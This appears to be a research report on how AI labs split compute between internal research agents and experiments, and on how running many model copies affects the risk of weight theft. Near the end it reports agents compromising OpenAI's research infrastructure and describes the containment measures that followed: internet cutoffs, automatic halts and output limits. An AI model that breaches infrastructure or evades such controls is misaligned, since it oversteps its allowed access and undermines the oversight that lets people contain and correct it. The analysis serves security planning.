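| Lab | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
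| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies also use AI chips for other work, such as recommending content, and Google rents many of its chips to outside customers.

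### Which figures isolate internal inference

We can't tell from most of these numbers what share of compute runs copies for research. The fleet totals combine research, training and inference. The split for Anthropic separates serving customers from everything else, because Epoch derived the inference figure from the company's gross margin, which reflects the cost of serving customers. Any copies that Anthropic's own staff ran must therefore be counted in the other categories, most likely R&D compute. OpenAI's inference figure for 2024 probably also covers only its users, since $1.8 billion on $3.7 billion of revenue implies a plausible margin of about 50%.

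One disclosure, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), does isolate internal use. It reported in July 2026 that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The wording implies that OpenAI counts these copies as research, so they are probably not part of the 44%. OpenAI didn't publish the share itself, but it must have been at most 1% in January, since it can't have exceeded 100% in July, and it was probably far lower. If it was 2% in July, for example, it was 0.02% in January.

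OpenAI also reported that its internal use of agents, measured in tokens, had grown about 22-fold. Total research compute was growing too, so the compute for coding inference must have risen more than 100-fold while tokens rose only 22-fold. Either each token took at least four and a half times as much compute, perhaps because staff moved to larger models and longer contexts, or the token count includes teams such as sales, whose use grew more slowly.

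The share of compute that research agents use can only be estimated from spending. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If October's pace lasted a year, the researchers' usage described earlier, corrected for skew and profit, would be about 1–4% of that. If R&D still gets about half of the compute, research agents would use 2–8% of R&D compute.

### Copies and their experiments

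Agents get a small share of a lab's compute despite being so useful, partly because they are new and their use is still growing fast. But the share could stay small even after copies take over most of the research, because the experiments they propose also need chips to run.

In a hypothetical example, a copy costs $50 an hour and needs two hours to design an experiment and read the results. The experiment uses 64 H100s for ten hours. At $2 per chip-hour, about the market rate that Epoch AI used for 2024, the chips cost $1,280 and the copy costs $100, so the copy accounts for 7% of the total cost. If the copy's price fell to $5 an hour and nothing else changed, its share would fall to 0.8%.

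If copies were cheaper, though, a lab would probably also change how much planning they do. Suppose a copy could spend 24 hours on planning and then get the same answer from an experiment a quarter of the size. At $50 an hour, the extra planning isn't worthwhile, because it would raise the total from $1,380 to $1,520. At $5 an hour it is, because the total falls from $1,290 to $440, and copies then account for 27% of it. So cheaper copies could take a smaller or larger share of compute, depending on how well extra planning can replace experiments.

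### When the best share is constant

Economists often combine two inputs with a Cobb-Douglas function. Applied to a lab that divides a fixed amount of research compute between copies and experiments, it looks like this:

research effort = (efficiency × copy compute)^α × (experiment compute)^(1 − α)

Efficiency is the amount of research work the copies do per unit of compute. The exponent α is the percentage by which research effort rises when the copies' work rises by 1%.

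If copies get a share x of the compute, shifting a little more to them raises research effort as long as α/x is greater than (1 − α)/(1 − x). The two sides are equal when x = α, so the best share for copies equals their exponent, regardless of how efficiently they run. With an α of 0.3, the lab should give copies 30% of its research compute, however much compute each copy needs. If each copy needed a hundredth as much, the lab would run 100 times as many on the same chips, and research effort would rise fourfold.

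A lab can be far from the best share and lose little research effort. With an α of 0.3, giving copies 20% of compute instead of the best share of 30% reduces research effort by only 3%, and giving them 6% reduces it by about a quarter. The share a lab chooses is therefore weak evidence about the true value of α. The best share also depends on the parallelization penalty if it affects copies more than experiments. If doubling the copies' work counted as only 1.4 times as much (a λ of 0.5) while experiments had no penalty, the best share would fall from 30% to 18%.

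Cunningham and colleagues apply the same principle to a lab's whole research budget, including salaries. If a lab chooses the lowest-cost mix of inputs, a 1% increase in any input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. In their model, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has the same effect as running 15–30% more copies, so it raises research effort by 15–30% multiplied by the copies' share of spending. For the feedback from better models to faster research to sustain itself, each point would have to raise research effort by 15%, which would require copies to take between half and all of the research budget.

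Even Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the recent gain, 9% per point, would imply that copies take 30–60% of the budget, far more than any of the spending figures suggest. They think the 9% is probably too high, because it comes from engineers' own estimates of how much faster they work. Labs may also be giving copies well below the best share of the budget, which would fit the 100-fold increase at OpenAI.

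### When it changes with the price of copies

The Cobb-Douglas function builds in a particular assumption about how well copies can replace experiments. A more general function, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), leaves that open:

research effort = [w × (efficiency × copy compute)^((s − 1)/s) + (1 − w) × (experiment compute)^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1))

Here w is the weight on the copies' work and s is the elasticity of substitution. If the price of copies falls by 1% relative to experiments, the lab uses about s% more of their work for each unit of experiments. At s = 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like a car's body and its wheels. At s = 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. The lab does best when the last unit of compute adds as much in either use, which gives:

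copy compute / experiment compute = (w / (1 − w))^s × efficiency^(s − 1)

Only efficiency relative to experiments matters, so progress that made both equally cheaper would leave the split unchanged.

Suppose the lab starts with a 30:70 split, which is about the ratio of research copies to experiments in *AI 2027*'s forecast for early 2027, when copies get 6% of the whole lab's compute. Copies then become 100 times cheaper. If s is 0.5, the ratio changes by a factor of 100^(−0.5), or one tenth. It falls from 0.43 to 0.043, which leaves copies with about 4% of the research compute. If s is greater than 1, the exponent is positive and the share rises instead:

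| s | Copies' share after they become 100 times cheaper | Number of copies | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 14 times as many | 1.9× |
| 0.8 | 15% | 49 times as many | 2.7× |
| 1 | 30% | 100 times as many | 4.0× |
| 1.2 | 52% | 173 times as many | 6.5× |
| 2 | 98% | 326 times as many | 31× |

In the first row, the lab runs 14 times as many copies even though it gives them far less hardware. Keeping the old 30% would be a mistake, because research effort would rise by a factor of only 1.4. But the gain is limited even with the best split. With an s of 0.5, copies that used no compute would only double research effort, because experiments would already have all the lab's research compute.

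These are shares of the compute used for copies and experiments together. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's compute was left after serving customers and doing final training runs, assuming those runs still took a tenth of R&D compute. Thirty percent of that half is about 15% of the lab's total compute, and 4% of that half is about 2% of the total.

If the cost of a given level of AI performance kept falling 13-fold a year, copies as good as today's would become 100 times cheaper in less than two years. But a lab would probably switch to more capable and more expensive models, so its cost per copy would fall by less.

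Better models can also raise the copies' share by doing tasks that they couldn't do before. In Tadepalli's model, greater capability spreads inference compute over more research tasks, while greater efficiency gets more work from the same compute. The copies' share could therefore rise for some time while a lab's models are learning new parts of the job, even if s is below 1. This has probably been happening at OpenAI, so the rapid increase there doesn't show that s is above 1.

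### Attempts to measure substitution

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate s from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one lab in one year, though the periods they list for the labs add up to only 25 years. Few copies were doing research then, so the paper measured how well compute could replace human researchers. The result applies to copies if a copy can do a researcher's job.

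Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu asked how strongly labs responded:

log(research compute / employees) = s × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

If compute became 10% cheaper relative to wages and labs used about 20% more of it per employee, s would be about 2. If they used only 5% more, s would be about 0.5. The constant could differ between labs to allow for lasting differences in productivity.

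In this version s came out at 2.58, meaning that compute and researchers are good substitutes. But a chip-hour covers a smaller share of an experiment as the leading models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments near the scale of the leading models. This required adding training compute to the regression. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

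If the copies started with 30% of the compute and became 100 times cheaper, their share would rise to 99.8% with an s of 2.58 and fall to 0.4% with an s of zero.

Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with other samples and methods:

| Sample or method | s with raw compute | s with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
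| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the second column. In the first column, however, calculating compute prices differently lowers s from well above 1 to 0.89. At that value, if copies became 100 times cheaper, their share would fall from 30% to 21%.

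The measure of research compute is the weakest part of the data, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch's breakdown of OpenAI's spending that year suggests that it spent nine times as much on other R&D as on final training runs. An error in this ratio would bias s only if labs had shifted compute towards or away from experiments, because the regression uses only changes over time.

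This assumption weakens the second version more. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression and cancels out, so the estimate of s depends entirely on how headcount changed with prices. The headcount includes everyone at the company, not just researchers. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong", and it is at most weak evidence that s is near zero.

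The second version is still worth taking seriously, because adding training compute to the regression changed the result drastically, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The disagreement is about whether labs can test ideas at small scale. If researchers can predict how an idea will work in a large model from a run a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand such tests with the compute needed for one large run. If the copies were better than people at making these predictions, they could get more from the same experiment compute.

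Later work hasn't settled the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that labs randomly vary how much labor and experiment compute some teams get. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 (range 0 to 0.83) is for substitution between research tasks and comes mostly from models of the wider economy. He leaves the question of how to divide compute between copies and experiments to future research.

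Some evidence from OpenAI is at least consistent with an s below 1. The company reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as researchers used more coding agents, and that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease. But OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot, so the extra experiments may have had little to do with the agents. An s somewhat below 1 seems the most reasonable guess, since ideas about large models eventually need large tests. If that is right, then once copies could do most of the work, their share of research compute would fall as each copy needed less compute to run.

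### Rollouts and synthetic data

A small share for research agents doesn't mean that a lab runs few copies of its strongest model, because the rollouts and synthetic data in its R&D budget also come from running models. Reinforcement learning depends heavily on agents that run programs. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service that it used for training, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply. (A container is an isolated environment in which an agent can run programs.)

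Safety testing adds to this internal inference. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used about 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated attempts to get past the model's safeguards. All the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done this work in about eight minutes.

As an invented example, suppose a lab uses 45% of its compute to serve customers and 55% for R&D. Research agents use 3% of the lab's total compute, and synthetic data uses 7%. Reinforcement learning uses 20%, about two thirds of which goes to generating rollouts, or 13% of the total. Internal inference, the sum of research agents, synthetic data and rollouts, is then 23% of the total, nearly eight times the research agents' share. Adding customer use brings all inference to 68%, although the lab's accounts would list only the 45% for customers as inference. Not all of the 23% would run the strongest model, since a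 lab can generate synthetic data with a smaller one. But rollouts come from the model being trained, which may be newer than any model the research agents use.

Research agents' compute use can also grow a lot with little effect on the lab's overall split of compute. If their share in this example had risen 100-fold, from 0.03% to 3%, while the rest of internal inference stayed at 20%, total internal inference would have grown only from 20.03% to 23% of the lab's compute.

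## What the numbers mean for the risk of weight theft

Every machine that runs a lab's strongest model, whether for research agents, rollouts or customers, needs the model's weights in memory. A thief who copied those weights would have the product of all the model's training and could run it without the lab's restrictions. One proposed precaution is to withhold the strongest model from customers and use it only for research, inside a sealed facility.

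Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies are already debating internally whether to stop releasing future frontier models and reserve them for internal use. Both have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones. The main worry in the debate is that people can't reliably control the models, but keeping a model internal would also change how exposed its weights are to theft.

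### How many sets of weights there would be

A lab with a million research copies would not have a million sets of weights to guard, because many copies share each replica. In the AI 2027 forecast, 4,000 inference chips run 300,000 copies in early 2027. Dean considers replicas that occupy anywhere from one chip to ten, so those chips would hold between 400 and 4,000 replicas. With Dean's figures of 5 TB for the weights and 25 GB of cached state per copy, the memory formula gives these speeds:

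| Chips per replica | Weight replicas | Copies per replica | Tokens per second, each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 75 | 105 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 300 | 230 |
| 10 | 400 | 750 | 303 |

Dean's average speed of 230 fits the middle row. Copies run faster when each replica covers more chips, so a lab that wants fast copies already has a reason to use fewer replicas, at least until communication between chips becomes the bottleneck. Dean expects that to be a severe problem for a single replica spread over 1,000 chips. With the same one to ten chips per replica, the forecast's million copies on 10,000 chips at the end of 2027 would need 1,000 to 10,000 replicas.

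### What withholding the model would remove

In Dean's breakdown for early 2027, serving customers takes 20% of the lab's compute, synthetic data 27% and research copies 6%. Training runs take 30%, and Dean expects nine tenths of that, or 27% of the lab's compute, to go to further training of the existing large model, which requires its weights. If this further training and the other three uses all used the strongest model, machines with 80% of the lab's compute would hold its weights. Withholding the model from customers would reduce that to 60%. If a smaller model wrote the synthetic data, the reduction would be from 53% to 33%.

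A real lab might see a larger reduction, since serving customers took about 44% of OpenAI's compute in 2025. But if the lab used the freed chips to run more research copies, as many machines would hold the weights as before. Dean expects something similar in 2027, with the lab delaying the release of its best models because they are so useful for its own research.

The larger benefit of keeping a model from customers is probably that it needs fewer connections to the outside. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, points out that commercial models have to be available online at all times, which limits how far a lab can isolate them. If a model has no customers, the lab can cut many of those connections, and outsiders can't collect the model's answers to train an imitation. Mills describes a compromise in which labs keep their strongest models to themselves but offer access through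 products for fields such as science and mathematics. That would restore some of the connections, but the lab could restrict what each product sends out.

The sealed facility would have to be very large. Dean projects about 550 watts of data-center power per H100-equivalent in 2027. The chips for the research copies, equal to about 400,000 H100s, would need 220 megawatts, which a single site could plausibly supply. But the training and synthetic data generation that use the same weights would raise the total to about 2.3 gigawatts, more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. A lab would probably need several sealed sites with protected links between them. If it sealed off only the research copies, most of the machines that hold the weights would remain outside.

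### What grows with scale and what doesn't

Running more copies of a model increases the ways its weights could be stolen. More copies need more machines and eventually more sites, each with its own guards, technicians and suppliers. More administrators may need access to keep the machines running. The copies also need connections to the code they edit, the chips that run their experiments and the people who read their results.

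A thief needs to steal the weights from only one replica, however many a lab runs. When a lab adds replicas, its numbers of machines, sites and administrators don't all grow at the same rate. A lab that doubled the number of replicas in one building would have twice as many machines to look after but no new site, and perhaps no new administrators.

If each of n replicas had an independent probability p of theft over some period, the chance of losing the weights at least once would be:

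chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The probabilities in this table are invented, and only illustrate how the number of replicas affects the result:

| Assumed risk | 400 replicas | 4,000 replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Independent risk of 1 in 10,000 for each replica | 4% | 33% |
| Shared weakness with a 5% chance of causing a theft | 5% | 5% |
| The same shared weakness, plus an independent risk of 1 in a million for each replica | 5.0% | 5.4% |
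| One badly guarded replica with a 2% risk, and 1 in a million for each of the others | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The number of replicas matters much only in the first row, which is probably the least realistic. A lab's replicas mostly run the same software on the same kinds of machines under the same administrators. A serious weakness in any of these would expose all the replicas, whether there were 400 or 4,000.

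The last row illustrates RAND's warning that thieves can still take the weights from a less secure copy, however good the security is elsewhere. Finding and removing one neglected copy on a research server could therefore reduce the risk of theft more than removing thousands of well-guarded replicas.

A thief can run as many copies of a stolen model as the available chips allow, so the damage from a theft doesn't depend on how many copies the lab had. Dean expected China to have about 12% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, compared with 15–20% for the leading American lab. If a Chinese project stole the lab's model and used the same share of similar hardware for research, it could run 60–80% as many copies as the lab. In the *AI 2027* scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the predecessor of the model that OpenBrain runs as 200,000 copies in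 March 2027.

A lab can't undo the loss of its weights. By 2024, at least one leading model had leaked permanently, and RAND thought a second arguably had too.

### RAND's limits on locations and people

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and national security officials, and defined five security levels for model weights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The top three have the most bearing on a research facility:

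| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Where the weights may be | Examples of limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A small number of centrally managed locations | 100 people with flexible access but limited output, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, 20 who can make copies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Protected setups, physically separate from other systems | Hardware that limits total output to about 5% of the weights' size per year |
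| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot output the weights | At most 50 GB leaving the isolated network per month |

These measures restrict locations, people and data much more than they restrict the number of replicas. At SL4, a protected setup can be a single device or a whole data center, so thousands of replicas could run inside one protected boundary. But from SL3 upwards, several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights that the lab makes for a new data center.

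The experts disagreed most about the higher levels. Some thought a lab could not secure its weights unless it limited access to a few tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND itself thought restricted software interfaces could ease the conflict, because most people who use a model don't need to read its weights. It also judged in 2024 that no lab could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

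Copies of the model doing automated research would write much of the software that trains and runs it, so a cap of 100 people with access would achieve little if 300,000 copies had the same access. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers protect their critical AI software from theft by AI systems as well as by people, if rapid autonomous improvement to catastrophic capabilities becomes possible.

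Applying RAND's rules to the copies' work could take a lot of staff time. From SL3 upwards, at least two people must approve each change to sensitive code. Suppose 300,000 copies each return two results a day and 1% of the results change such code. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on every change, the 6,000 daily changes would occupy 750 people full-time. The lab could cut this work by letting only a few copies work on sensitive code, which would also reduce the number of programs that can reach the weights.

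### How much data has to leave

The copies in Dean's forecast for early 2027 write 69 million tokens per second. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 276 MB per second, which adds up to the size of the model's weights (5 TB) about every five hours. If all of this text left the facility, a limit on the volume of outgoing data would not protect the weights, because ordinary traffic would exceed their size several times a day.

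Most of the text can stay inside, though, because nobody outside needs a copy's reasoning, failed drafts or messages to other copies. If 1,000 researchers did nothing but read the copies' work for eight hours a day, at five tokens per second, they would read 144 GB of text in 250 working days. RAND's example limit of 5% would allow 250 GB a year for a 5 TB model, so all of that text would fit within it.

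A cautious lab would set a lower limit. Since a thief might be able to use part of the weights, RAND advises treating their effective size as at least ten times smaller than their size in memory. That would reduce the allowance to 25 GB a year, enough for about 170 full-time readers. Ordinary text compression could raise that several times, so the limit looks tight but workable. (RAND says that setting the right threshold needs more research.)

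A lab that serves customers can't impose such a limit, because it has to send them answers. If serving customers produced as much text per unit of compute as research did, the 20% of compute in Dean's forecast would generate 230 million tokens per second. That would use up the 250 GB allowance in less than five minutes. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and too harmful to legitimate use. Withholding the model from customers removes most of that legitimate use, which is probably the best security argument for withholding it.

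Training and data generation would also have to be inside the protected boundary. Synthetic data gets 4.5 times as much compute as the research copies, so at the same output per unit of compute, the data generated would match the size of the weights in a little over an hour. If the machines generating this data were inside the boundary and the training machines were outside, the link between them would have to carry far more than any of RAND's limits allow.

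Progress in AI would make output limits harder to enforce. By the last quarter of 2027, Dean's model shrinks to 2 trillion parameters, or about 1 TB at 4 bits each, while the research copies' output rises to 258 million tokens per second. The copies would then write as much data as the weights contain every 16 minutes, down from every five hours at the start of the year. The 5% limit would fall to 50 GB a year. RAND warned that output limits might stop working if much smaller models gained dangerous capabilities.

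Even a strict limit does little to protect the research results. A later RAND report extends the security levels to algorithmic insights, the ideas that make models better or cheaper to train. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) also separates the security of weights from that of algorithmic secrets. A lab can keep weights on a few secured servers, but insights are also in code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation. An important idea might fit on one page, and hundreds of thousands of research copies could produce many such ideas. A rival with enough chips could use stolen insights to train a similar model without obtaining the weights.

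### Standards and practice in 2026

Labs' published safety policies now commonly cover weight security. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds it in 11 policies, and thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety and security practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Such policies are weak evidence of how well a lab would withstand a determined state trying to steal its weights, since much depends on how the lab carries them out.

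Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research systems and reduced standing privileges (access rights that people or programs hold permanently). OpenAI was also strengthening network controls so that a breach of one workload would not automatically give wider access. These changes address the shared weaknesses that make the number of replicas almost irrelevant to the risk of weight theft.

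In October, OpenAI went further and stopped giving frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It then resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, the research copies in Dean's early-2027 forecast would write about 10 GB, or 0.2% of the size of the weights. A halt that fast would keep losses small if the lab noticed the leak in time, but a slow leak could go on for months before anyone gave the order.

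OpenAI introduced these controls after incidents involving its own models, so they are mainly meant to contain the models. They should still help against thieves, because training machines with no route to the internet are harder to reach from outside. But the ban on internet access applies to training. For models that staff use internally, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* emphasizes alignment tests and close monitoring, which isolate the models less than a sealed facility would.

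An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. This is right at least for theft, because valuable weights are on the training machines as soon as training has produced a capable model, before the lab has decided whether to release it or how many research copies to run.
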